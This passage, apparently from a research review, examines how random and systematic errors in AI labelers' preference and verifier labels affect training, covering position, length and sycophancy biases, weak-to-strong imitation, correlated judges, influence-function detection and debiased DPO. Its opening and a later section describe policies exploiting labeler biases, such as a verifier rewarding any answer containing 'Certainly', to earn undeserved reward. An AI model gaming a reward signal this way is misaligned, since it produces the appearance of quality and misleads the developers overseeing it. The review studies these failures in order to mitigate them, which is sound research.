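Some systematic errors give the policy nothing to exploit. When researchers replaced 10% of the answers in the answer key with a model's own typical mistakes, average accuracy on five math benchmarks fell by 1.5 points. When they replaced all of the answers, it fell by 9.8 points. These errors are far from random, but they depend on the question, so the policy can't learn a word or format that earns undeserved reward everywhere. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error determines whether training slows, stalls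 or collapses, and that its rate determines how severe that outcome is.

This conclusion fits the evidence, but the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most tasks were mathematical, and several of the main results come from a single run or a single pair of policy and judge. The review's distinction between random and systematic errors also comes from Egashira's study, so the review isn't an independent test of it.

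Training is probably less likely to stall with preference labels than with verifier marks. A verifier that accepts every answer containing "Certainly" gives them all the maximum reward. A labeler that gives the word a bonus must still choose between two responses that both contain it, and the bonus then cancels out, so the policy can pick up the habit and still learn about quality. Offline training also keeps the policy from searching for new triggers. Collapse is still possible if the favored feature correlates with bad answers and the bonus outweighs the difference in quality.

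### Comparisons of robot movements

Li and colleagues compared several kinds of error in preference labels for pairs of short movements by simulated robots, rather than pairs of texts. A program marked the movement with the higher true reward in each pair, and the researchers then reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels. They tested three walking or running robots and three robot arms, with five runs per setting.

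Their main training method was RIME, which tries to remove wrong labels. It trusts labels that roughly agree with the reward model's current predictions and reverses those that strongly disagree. Its designers had random flips in mind. The table compares its final performance under four other kinds of error with its performance under random flips at the same rate, over six tasks and four rates:

| Which labels are wrong | Worse than random flips |
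|---|---|
| Pairs of very similar movements | 18 of 24 |
| Pairs that the reward model scores as nearly tied | 19 of 24 |
| A combination of these two | 20 of 24 |
| Pairs that differ greatly in force or displacement | 9 of 24 |

The first three rows are pair-dependent errors, concentrated on pairs whose two options are hard to tell apart. They usually did more harm than random flips, probably because RIME has trouble detecting them. A wrong label on a near tie never differs much from the reward model's prediction, so the filter keeps it. The near-tie test also reversed every label in the chosen group, as Wu's test did, so the theory that errors on near ties are mild doesn't apply to it.

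Only the errors in the last row depend on a named feature, which is the force in the joints for the walking robots and the displacement of the hand for the robot arm. These errors reverse the true label whichever movement has more of the feature, so they don't directly favor it. They amount to a preference for low force only if the more forceful movement is usually the better one in the affected pairs. None of the four rows therefore reproduces a labeler like B, which errs in only one direction.

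RIME handled these force and displacement errors better than random flips in 15 of 24 comparisons. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can easily identify wrong labels when they are concentrated in one recognizable group. Results from PEBBLE, a method that doesn't filter labels, partly support this explanation. On the walking robots, PEBBLE did worse with the force errors than with random flips in 10 of 12 comparisons, while RIME did worse in only 5. On the robot arms, though, PEBBLE also did better with the feature-based errors in most comparisons. The results varied widely between runs, so small differences in these counts mean little.

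A filter designed for random errors can make results worse when the errors are systematic. On the running robot with 40% random flips, RIME, which filters labels, reached a return of 309, and PEBBLE, which doesn't, reached 234. When the same share of errors fell on similar, nearly tied movements, PEBBLE reached 280 and RIME almost zero.

Li and colleagues also used real AI labelers, which compared images from two simple tasks. In one, the policy had to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model mislabeled 46% of the pairs, but the policy trained on its labels reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for random flips at the same rate (closer to zero is better). Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs in which the pole leaned at nearly the same angle, so its labels on clearly different images were still informative. With a 32-billion-parameter labeler, which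 mislabeled 7% of the pairs, random errors did less harm than the model's own. The return was −22 with random errors and −158 with the model's, though each figure comes from a single run.

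## What kinds of error do AI labelers make, and do stronger models copy them?

In the cart task, the smaller Qwen labeler erred mostly on pairs that were hard to tell apart. AI labelers of text also have trouble with such pairs. They also give different answers to the same question, favor the response in a particular position in the prompt, and favor responses with certain features. If the pipeline shuffles the order of the responses, only the preferences for features still bias the labels in a consistent direction. A stronger model trained on the labels tends to copy the errors it can predict from the text, while the unpredictable errors largely average out.

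### How often AI labelers and people disagree

In 2024, Gao and colleagues compiled published comparisons from the early years of AI labeling, in which the disagreement ranged from 15% to about 42%. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, AI labelers disagreed with the reference labels on 15% to 34% of pairs, and crowd workers on 19% to 37%. The highest figure, about 42%, came from Meta's data on helpfulness and safety.

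A newer measurement with a small judge falls in the same range. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. Its verdicts differed from a human consensus on 30% to 41% of the answers, depending on the dataset and the examples in its prompt. The two human annotators differed from each other on about 15%.

These figures are not error rates, because people make mistakes too. If human labels are wrong with probability h and AI labels with probability a, independently of each other, the two disagree with probability

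a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)

If people mislabel 25% of pairs (h = 0.25) and errors are independent, an AI labeler that errs on only 10% of pairs disagrees with people on 30% of them. *PromptOps* (2026) recommends comparing a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another, and the latter gives a rough idea of h. Errors that people and the labeler share reduce disagreement, so they can make the labeler look more accurate than it is.

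### Inconsistency and position

Part of the disagreement arises because a judge can give different verdicts on the same comparison. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare the same two responses 50 times for each of 29 tasks. The flip rate, the share of runs that differed from the most common verdict, averaged 13.6%. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had eight tasks with flip rates above 20%.

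Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched responses. When the judges scored each response separately, the average gap was only 0.2 to 0.4 points out of 10, and high flip rates often occurred where the gap was near zero. These errors are therefore mostly pair-dependent, and the 13.6% rate is probably higher than the rate on ordinary data.

Even at that rate, inconsistency would explain only a minority of the errors. Suppose a labeler is wrong 30% of the time and departs from its usual verdict 14% of the time, at the same rate on every pair. If w is the share of pairs on which its usual verdict is wrong, then 0.86w + 0.14(1 − w) = 0.30, so w is about 0.22. About two thirds of the labeler's errors are then its usual verdicts.

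The order of the responses can matter more. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) showed judges 1,120 pairs of responses in both orders. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite contradicted itself on 25.3% of the pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Llama3-8B on 76.2%. A judge that chose at random would contradict itself on half of the pairs, or on two thirds if it could also declare ties, so Llama3-8B must have strongly favored one position.

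*BayesJudge* (2026) estimated how much the order of two responses affects an AI judge's choice, using SummEval, a set of summaries. All three judges favored the second response, with estimates of 0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and 2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If these are log-odds, the judges would pick the second of two equally good summaries 53%, 64% and 91% of the time, respectively.

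Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini instead prefers the first response, but the evidence is ambiguous. The order varied at random between runs, and the paper uses "response A" both for a particular text and for whichever text came first. A judge that always chose the same text would have split its votes between the two positions. Since many tasks had no flips, the wins for A probably reflect a preference for certain texts.

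When a pipeline shuffles the order of responses, a position preference acts mostly as extra noise on close calls. For example, an unbiased judge would choose a response that is better by 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale 73% of the time. A judge with a position bias of 2.35 on the same scale chooses it 97% of the time from the favored position and 21% from the other, or 59% on average. If the response is better by 4, the biased judge chooses it 92% of the time on average, compared with 98% for the unbiased judge. Asking the judge in both orders and averaging the probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did, puts the better response ahead in both cases.

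### Preferences for features

Shuffling the order of responses does not reduce a labeler's preferences for length, format, tone or agreement, because these features stay the same in any position. It also does not reduce self-preference, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes as a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs over those of other models.

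Written principles don't reliably prevent such preferences. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria. Three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) each scored a set of responses on 89 of these criteria, then ranked the same responses using the constitution as a guide. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each model's rankings. A positive weight on a criterion means that the model ranked responses higher when they scored higher on that criterion, with the other scores equal.

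The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. To score sycophancy, the grader compared each response with new responses to an altered prompt, for example one without the user's opinion, so agreement that would have occurred anyway should not have counted.

Gemma's positive weight on sycophancy doesn't prove that Gemma ranked responses higher because they were sycophantic. Sycophantic responses may have had other qualities that the remaining scores measured badly, and Gemma did both the scoring and the ranking. A reward fitted to these rankings favors sycophancy either way. When the researchers replaced the fitted weight with a penalty and trained on the highest-scoring responses, the models' ratings of a text depended less on whether the user claimed to like it.

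A labeler's prompt can also tilt its errors without changing their number much. Ahmad and colleagues gave their judge four worked examples and varied how many of them ended in acceptance. On one dataset of 200 answers, of which the human consensus accepted 56.5%, the results were:

| Examples ending in acceptance | Answers the judge accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
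| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 31.5% |
| 2 of 4, first set | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 41.0% |
| 2 of 4, second set | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 34.5% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 36.5% |

The last set produced an unremarkable error rate, but nine in ten of its errors were wrongful acceptances. Wrongful acceptances also outnumbered wrongful rejections in a second dataset, 52 to 13. The researchers tested only one set with three acceptances, and its mix of question types also differed, so the examples' verdicts may not explain the whole effect.

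This kind of leniency is a bigger problem for training on accept-or-reject verdicts than on preference pairs, where an equal bonus for both responses cancels out.

### Are human labels noisy and AI labels biased?

It is not very accurate, as a general rule, to say that human labels have high noise and low bias, or that AI labels have low noise and high bias. Lambert repeats this rule of thumb, and the publisher Manning includes it in its summary of his book.

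*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) treats human evaluation as unbiased but noisy, where the noise comes from having few labels. Human labels are unbiased by definition if the goal is to predict what people like these raters prefer, but not if the goal is to measure quality. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback on generated text, lists several systematic biases. For example, annotators who see a text in isolation may rate it too highly because they fail to consider better alternatives. Gaebler and colleagues add that human judgments can favor sycophancy. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) accordingly treats agreement with human labels as a noisy target rather than as the truth.

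The second half is not much better supported, since AI labelers can contradict themselves when a query is repeated or its order is reversed. Yagubyan cites an earlier finding that human evaluators are inconsistent on about 20% of pairs, which is not far from the judges' 13.6%, although the tasks and definitions differ.

The rule does capture a difference in how developers collect labels. A human dataset usually combines labels from many raters. If one rater likes long answers and another likes short ones, their preferences partly cancel and look like noise, and only the average preference remains as a bias. A single AI labeler applies the same preference to every pair. A group of people can be less biased than a single AI labeler even if each person is just as biased, but only if their preferences differ, and many raters seem to share the same preference about length.

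### Four tests for a labeler

A developer can find out which errors a labeler makes by repeating queries, swapping the order of the two responses, editing one feature of a response at a time, and comparing the labels with trusted ones. Only the last test needs trusted labels, but the editing test needs human judgments to show whether a preference is an error.

Repeating a query with the same wording and order measures sampling randomness. It can't reveal a consistent bias, such as always picking the longer response, because the verdict stays the same each time. The flip rate, which is the share of runs that differ from the usual verdict, understates how often two runs disagree. If the flip rate is 14%, two runs disagree 24% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model chooses its most probable answer, reduced inconsistency in Yagubyan's tests but did not eliminate it. Rewording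 the prompt changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested, so a repeatable verdict may still depend on irrelevant wording.

Swapping the order of the two responses measures position bias, but a single swap mixes it with sampling randomness. To separate them, the developer has to compare how often the labeler contradicts itself when the order changes with how often it does so when the order stays the same. *DIAL* (2026), which estimates order effects separately from agreement with people, notes that sensitivity to order varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison, so the test pairs should resemble the training pairs. The test does not detect length bias, because a labeler that always picks the longer response makes the same choice in both orders.

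That labeler fails the third test, which compares two versions of a response that differ in only one feature. This is the best way to show that the feature itself causes the preference. It doesn't show whether the preference is justified, so Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked people to judge their edited pairs. It also doesn't show how often the feature decides a comparison between ordinary responses.

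*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* measures bias only on pairs that the judge first got right, to separate bias from lack of ability. This makes a reversal easier to attribute to bias, but it probably leaves out many close calls, where a small bias is most likely to change the verdict.

Detecting small biases also requires large tests. In the earlier example, a length bonus that made the longer response win 52.5% of the time lengthened the average response by one standard deviation at β = 0.1. A test would need 1,600 edited pairs for a 52.5% win rate to be two standard errors above 50%. The tests described earlier used 100 or 200 edited pairs per feature.

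The fourth test looks for patterns in the labeler's errors on ordinary pairs. Let t be 1 if the trusted label favors response y and −1 if it favors y′, and let φ measure a feature such as length. The developer then fits

P(labeler marks y) = σ( a · t + b · [φ(y) − φ(y′)] )

Here a measures how strongly the labeler follows the trusted labels, and b measures how strongly the feature shifts its choices. Suppose φ is 1 for the longer response and 0 for the shorter one, and a labeler errs on 10% of pairs where the longer response is better and on 30% where it is worse. The fit gives a = 1.52 and b = 0.68. If the two error rates were equal, b would be zero. Adding terms for lists, tone or agreement can separate the effects of features that often occur together, if the sample has enough pairs in which they differ.

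A positive b doesn't prove that the labeler favors longer responses. Mistakes on pairs where the two responses are close in quality also produce a positive b if the longer response is usually the worse one in those pairs. The developer can use the edited pairs to find out whether length is the cause.

The regression also can't detect a bias that the trusted raters share. Agreement with another AI judge can't replace trusted labels, because different judges often make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), for example, AI judges repeated another model's most confident errors in 96% of verdicts, compared with an expected 50%.

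An AI labeler's errors may also differ depending on which model wrote the responses. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) estimates a labeler's bias by having it label pairs that people have already labeled. If those pairs came from a different model than the training responses, the method gives more weight to pairs that the model that wrote the training responses would have been more likely to produce.

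### What a stronger student copies

When the labeler is weaker than the model it trains, a model that copied the labels exactly would waste some of its ability. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They fine-tuned small models on correct labels, used them to label new examples, and fine-tuned stronger models on those labels. The stronger models consistently outperformed their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the performance of a GPT-2-level supervisor and its own performance when trained on correct labels. Results were much worse for reward models.

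In Appendix E, the researchers tested how the outcome depends on the kind of error. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal representation while the model stays fixed. The representation came from a mid-sized model in the GPT-4 family as it read science questions. The weak supervisor could use only some of the representation's features. The student could use all of them, so it could reproduce all of the supervisor's mistakes. For comparison, the researchers flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. They also tested a mixture by adding random flips to one supervisor's labels.

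| Errors in the labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| Errors the student can reproduce | Little or no better than the supervisor |
| Random flips at the same error rate | Much more accurate than the labels |
| Mixture of the two | Close to the supervisor's accuracy before the random flips |

In the first case, the student agreed with the supervisor's labels on new questions much more often than those labels were right, so it had learned the errors along with the task. In the mixture, it recovered from the random flips but not from the supervisor's own errors. Likewise, in preference training, random flips weaken the reward, while a consistent bonus becomes part of it. But the experiment was deliberately simple. The questions had right and wrong answers, and nobody trained a policy on the student's judgments.

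In further tests, the researchers fine-tuned students on six sets of labels that had the same accuracy but different errors, and the results varied widely. Students trained on a weak model's natural errors often improved at first and later began to learn the mistakes. They began to learn them much sooner when all the wrong labels were on the longest prompts. When the errors were random flips, students often kept improving throughout training.

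In an extreme case, the researchers added the weak label to every prompt as the user's opinion, followed by a question about what the model thought. The student could match the labels by repeating the opinion, and it recovered only 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. Adding a loss term that encourages confident predictions raised recovery to about 80% on the original tasks, but only to about 5% here.

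In the main experiments, the strongest students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did, which surprised the researchers. They warn, however, that future models may be much better at imitating human supervisors. Adding random noise to the weak labels made them harder to imitate early in training but did not improve the final result.

### A small judge in preference training

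In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested weak labelers on open-ended tasks (math problems, database queries and instruction following). A small model wrote imperfect example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned a larger model on them. A judge built from the same small model then compared the larger model's responses to create preference pairs for DPO. The models had 2 billion to 70 billion parameters.

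Fine-tuning on examples written by small models made the larger models better than those small models. DPO on the small judge's labels then improved the larger models little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse. In math, DPO did improve the same starting model when a perfect judge supplied the comparisons, so the small judge's mistakes caused at least part of the problem.

The best KL weight, β, also changed. A smaller β gave better results with perfect comparisons, but with the small judge only a narrow range of fairly large values led to any improvement. Gao and colleagues had found that a larger β generally did not help against random flips or noise on close comparisons. This contrast is expected in theory if the small judge's errors are systematic, because a larger β limits the effect of a false bonus but only adds to the shrinkage that random flips cause.

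The contrast is suggestive, but the two studies used different tasks and models. Ye and colleagues also did not test random label flips at the judge's error rate, so their experiment does not show whether DPO, which failed with this judge, would have succeeded with an equally inaccurate judge whose errors were random.

They also tried three losses that address noisy preferences: label smoothing, robust DPO and identity preference optimization (IPO), which aims to prevent overfitting when preferences are nearly certain. Their own method was iterative label refinement. In each round of refinement, the judge compares the existing example answers with new ones from the larger model. The preferred new answers replace up to 15% of the old ones, and the researchers then fine-tune a fresh model on the revised set. A 7-billion-parameter model supervised by a 2-billion-parameter one reached these accuracies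 on the GSM8K math problems:

| Method | After round 1 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 34.1% |
| IPO | 36.0% | 34.6% |
| Label smoothing | 35.9% | 35.3% |
| Robust DPO | 35.7% | 33.9% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.9% |

Label smoothing did slightly better than DPO, and robust DPO did slightly worse. This order fits the earlier calculations for Labeler B, because smoothing acts like a larger KL weight and robust DPO magnifies the false bonus. But the differences are only about one point and could easily be due to chance.

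Refinement may do better because it doesn't multiply the judge's preferences by 1/β. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, a round of refinement keeps the longer one in about 70% of comparisons. At β = 0.1, the optimal DPO policy for the same preference would almost always produce long answers.

Using only the judge's most confident labels helped, but not enough. The DPO results above used the 15% of comparisons about which the small judge was most confident, and accuracy after one round was 36%, compared with 32% when all the comparisons were used. Burns and colleagues had found that such filtering helped when around 60% of the weak labels were correct, but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%.

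In a smaller experiment with people who had at most a minute per comparison, DPO did improve the model, though less than refinement did. Ye and colleagues think the comparisons remained fairly easy despite the time limit because the instructions were simple.

Research from 2026 leaves open how much of a small labeler's error a stronger student copies. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 1.7 billion parameters, and tests them on preferences that differ from the training data. Its basic measure is accuracy on preference pairs, which is the same whether a student copied its labeler's mistakes or made as many of its own. A direct test of copying would take the pairs that the labeler got wrong and compare the student's verdicts on them with those of a student trained on correct labels.

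*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) argues that a weak model's labels can be more effective than human ones. This doesn't rule out copying, because a student could inherit all of the weak model's predictable errors and still do better than one trained on human labels, if the human labels contain more errors or more harmful ones.

In online training, a student can also find labeler errors that do not appear in any fixed set of labels. For example, the policy that Plesner and colleagues trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge may have found kinds of judge mistakes that a test on the starting model's responses would have missed.

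## Do more labels, more judges or a few trusted labels remove the error?

More labels average out random flips but leave a systematic error in place. Adding judges removes only the errors that most of the judges don't share. A small set of trusted labels can correct a systematic error, provided the trusted raters don't have the same bias. Developers have little evidence to guide the choice, because researchers tend to test a remedy on one kind of error at a time. Gupta and Joshi reviewed remedies for verifier errors and found that most had been tested this way.

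### More labels and more votes

Labeling more pairs only makes a biased estimate more precise, as the earlier example of a preference for length showed. Developers can instead collect several labels on each pair and take the majority. If five judges each mislabel 20% of pairs independently, the majority is wrong when three, four or five of them err:

10 · 0.2³ · 0.8² + 5 · 0.2⁴ · 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

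Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to 5.8%. If all five judges make the same errors, it stays at 20%. Real judges often fall somewhere in between, because they find the same pairs difficult. The table assumes that they vote independently on any given pair but err on the same group of pairs:

| Share of pairs in the difficult group | Each judge's error rate in that group | Overall error rate of one judge | Overall error rate of the majority |
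|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 15.9% |
| 25% | 80% | 20% | 23.6% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 20% |

Judges that err 40% of the time on half of the pairs can resemble Labeler B, whose errors all favor the longer response. Voting among five such judges removes only a fifth of the errors, and the rest still favor the longer response. If the judges instead err 80% of the time on a quarter of the pairs, voting makes the labels worse, because most of the judges are usually wrong on those pairs.

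Asking one judge repeatedly has the same limit. The labeler in the earlier example was wrong 30% of the time, and its usual verdict was wrong on about 22% of pairs, so taking the majority of many repeated answers could lower its error rate to that level but no further.

### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how independent real judges are by testing nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, about how sentences relate to one another. A hundred people had labeled each question, and their majority answer counted as correct. The models also judged 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench.

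Kohli summarized the overlap in their errors as an effective number of votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The formula gives k votes if the errors are uncorrelated and one vote if they are identical. On MNLI, φ was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 votes. On RewardBench, they were equivalent to 2.0. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the MNLI figure above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

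| Dataset | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

Even unanimity was weak evidence, since all nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Choosing judges from different developers would not have helped much. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 between families, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli also tried weighting the votes by accuracy and estimating each judge's pattern of mistakes, but the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority's accuracy and the predicted accuracy.

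Some of the shared errors on the three language datasets may be reasonable answers to disputed questions. At least 80% of people agreed on the answer to only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI questions. This explanation is less likely for RewardBench, where the judges' errors were just as correlated. A developer who uses the best judge instead of voting still needs trusted labels to find out which judge is best.

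Judges' errors can be correlated without favoring a feature, since the judges may find the same questions confusing. On MNLI, though, the errors also leaned toward one answer. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", which was the right answer to only 16.5% of the questions.

A model can learn from trusted labels how to combine the judges' scores, which could in principle correct for a bias the judges share. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) tested such a model with simulated human ratings. The model tolerated some noise in the ratings, but did much worse when raters distorted their scores systematically, for example by consistently scoring up to two points too high or too low. A constant offset would cancel out in a preference pair, so this distortion matters more for scores than for comparisons.

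### What filters keep

A confidence filter keeps a pair only if the labeler strongly prefers one response. This removes close calls, where random noise causes most of its errors, but it can also remove correct labels that go against the labeler's bias. A strong bias can also make the labeler confident in a wrong label, so that the filter keeps it. For example, if a labeler adds 2 points to a flattering response that is truly worse by 0.5, it prefers that response by 1.5 points. A filter that requires a gap of at least 1 point would keep this wrong label.

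Strict filtering can also hurt performance when the labels are good. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), discarding the 90% of pairs with the smallest score gaps sharply reduced performance on two instruction-following benchmarks. The researchers conclude that training benefits from some of the harder pairs.

A filter can do better if it draws on trusted data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a filter that checks each label against two reward models, one of them trained on human-verified preferences. It keeps labels that both models support and reverses labels that they contradict. People agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it reversed. With either of two older reward models as the filter, the figures were only 69% or 72% for kept labels and 57% or 61% for reversed ones. The verified data probably explains part of the gap,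 but the models differ in other ways too.

### Tracing biased labels with a trusted set

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used a trusted set to search for individual bad labels. An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example had slightly more weight. For preference pair i, the estimated effect on the trusted set's loss is

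influence = −g_trustedᵀ · H⁻¹ · gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient of that pair's loss, g_trusted is the gradient of the total loss on the trusted set, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the pair more weight would make the reward model worse at predicting the trusted labels, so the pair deserves suspicion. Computing H⁻¹ exactly is impractical for a language model, so the researchers approximated it and compressed the gradients.

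They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor longer responses. In a separate experiment, they flipped 4.17% to favor sycophantic ones. To find the length flips, they used 2,629 trusted pairs in which the better response was also concise, and to find the sycophancy flips, 171 pairs in which the better response was objective.

The measure of success, AUC, is the chance that a flipped pair gets a higher suspicion score than an unflipped one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Influence functions reached 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy. Detectors based on the reward model's own confidence reached only 0.62 and 0.59, which supports the concern that confidence filters miss biased labels. Detection accuracy leveled off at about 50 trusted pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy.

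An AUC of 0.80 is still too low for automatic correction. At a threshold that catches 80% of the length flips, the method also flags 34% of the unflipped pairs. Because flips are rare, it flags about 790 flipped pairs and 4,700 others. Some of the others may contain natural errors, so the researchers also applied the method to the original human labels. Four annotators, two of whom wrote the paper, reviewed the 100 most suspicious pairs without seeing the labels. They judged 47 labels wrong and 38 right, and considered the other 15 pairs ties. In a random sample of 100 pairs, 13 labels were judged wrong. Reversing all 100 suspicious labels would have corrected 47 and spoiled 38, so the method is more useful for deciding which pairs people should recheck.

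The choice of trusted pairs matters a lot. When the better response in every trusted pair was the longer one, the AUC fell to 0.20, so the method mostly flagged the wrong pairs. Trusted pairs about concise responses from a different dataset gave an AUC of 0.62.

A one-sided trusted set can also overcorrect. Min and colleagues reversed the labels of the most suspicious 9.84% of pairs and retrained the reward model. On pairs where the concise response is better, its accuracy rose from 50% to 64%, compared with 59% for a model trained without the inserted flips. On pairs where the longer response is better, its accuracy fell from 45% to 38%, compared with 42% for the model without flips. The researchers suggest that the method also removed length bias already present in the human data. But every trusted pair favored brevity, so the method may instead have added a bias toward short responses,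 which would produce the same numbers.

### Subtracting the gap between AI and human labels

Debiased DPO uses trusted labels to correct the training loss as a whole, without deciding which AI labels are wrong. Mixing a few human labels into a large AI-labeled dataset doesn't do this, because the AI labels outnumber them and pull the policy toward the AI's preferences. Xia and colleagues instead have the AI labeler mark the pairs that people have already labeled, and measure the difference. With ℓ as the ordinary DPO loss, their corrected loss is

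(average of ℓ with AI labels) + (average of w · [ℓ with human labels − ℓ with AI labels])

The first average covers the large AI-labeled set, and the second covers the smaller human-labeled one. The weight w adjusts for differences between the responses in the two sets. If the weights are right, the AI terms cancel on average, leaving the loss that human labels would have produced.

The bracket is zero when the human and the AI agree on a pair and −z when they disagree, where z is the learned reward gap in favor of the response the human chose. Every disagreement therefore pushes the policy toward the human's choice with the same strength, whatever the size of z.

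Labeler B chooses the longer response in 70% of the AI-labeled pairs. Suppose the human-labeled pairs are similar, and B also chooses the longer response in 70% of them, while people choose it in 50%. The corrected share is 70% + (50% − 70%) = 50%, which removes the false reward for length. Unlike the robust losses discussed earlier, this correction doesn't require any assumption about how the labeler errs, and it works even if nobody knows that length is the problem.

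The corrected share is still uncertain because the human sample is small. If B disagrees with people on 20% of pairs, always in favor of length, the standard error of the corrected share is 0.4/√n for n human labels, even with unlimited AI labels. Using only the human labels would give 0.5/√n, so adding the AI labels helps no more than raising the human sample from 100 to 156. With 5% disagreement, the equivalent increase would be from 100 to 526. If the labeler disagreed on more than 25% of pairs with no overall lean, the corrected estimate would be noisier than one from the human labels alone. Kohli cites a related result for evaluation, a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that debiasing can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

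### What the guarantee assumes

Xia and colleagues assume that human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the policy can represent the correct reward, and that rewards are bounded. Both sets must draw on the same distribution of prompts. The human-labeled responses must also cover the kinds of responses in the AI-labeled set well enough to keep the weights from becoming too extreme. Under these assumptions, the trained policy's expected reward differs from that of the ideal policy by an amount of order

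(1/(βε)) · [ (v/N)^(1/4) + (vν/n)^(1/4) + √ν · (error in the weights) ]

N and n are the numbers of AI-labeled and human-labeled pairs, v measures the complexity of the policy class, and ν is the rate at which the AI disagrees with people. With correct weights, the bound shrinks to zero as both datasets grow, even if the AI labeler never improves. With wrong weights and a constant rate of disagreement, part of the error can remain however much data the developer collects. Because of the fourth roots, halving either of the first two terms takes 16 times as much data. Stronger conditions replace the fourth roots with square roots.

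The bound shows how the error depends on the amount of data, the disagreement rate and the weights, but it can't predict the actual error for a language model. It divides by ε, a lower limit on the probability the reference policy gives to any response, and ε is almost zero for responses of normal length.

The assumption of bounded rewards also leaves out a practical risk. When the labels on a pair disagree, the correction −z keeps falling as the gap grows, so a large network could lower the loss by memorizing that pair. Robust DPO has the same weakness.

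*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to image generation and proves that a persistent AI bias does not prevent convergence if the human-labeled pairs are a random sample. In its formula, if people have labeled a quarter of the pairs, a human label that contradicts the AI moves the training target four times as far as replacing the AI label would. The AI labeler must also be independent of the human labels. If a developer trains the labeler on them first, it will seem more accurate on those pairs than it is on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

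### Tests of debiased DPO

Xia and colleagues gave their AI labelers a different bias in each of three tasks. For movie reviews, the labeler favored the first response when two scores were close. For summaries, it favored longer ones, and for dialogue, it favored text to which it assigned high probability. The labelers agreed with the target labels on only 63% to 67% of pairs. By default, 20% of the training pairs had target labels.

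| Task and evaluator | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on target labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, sentiment model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

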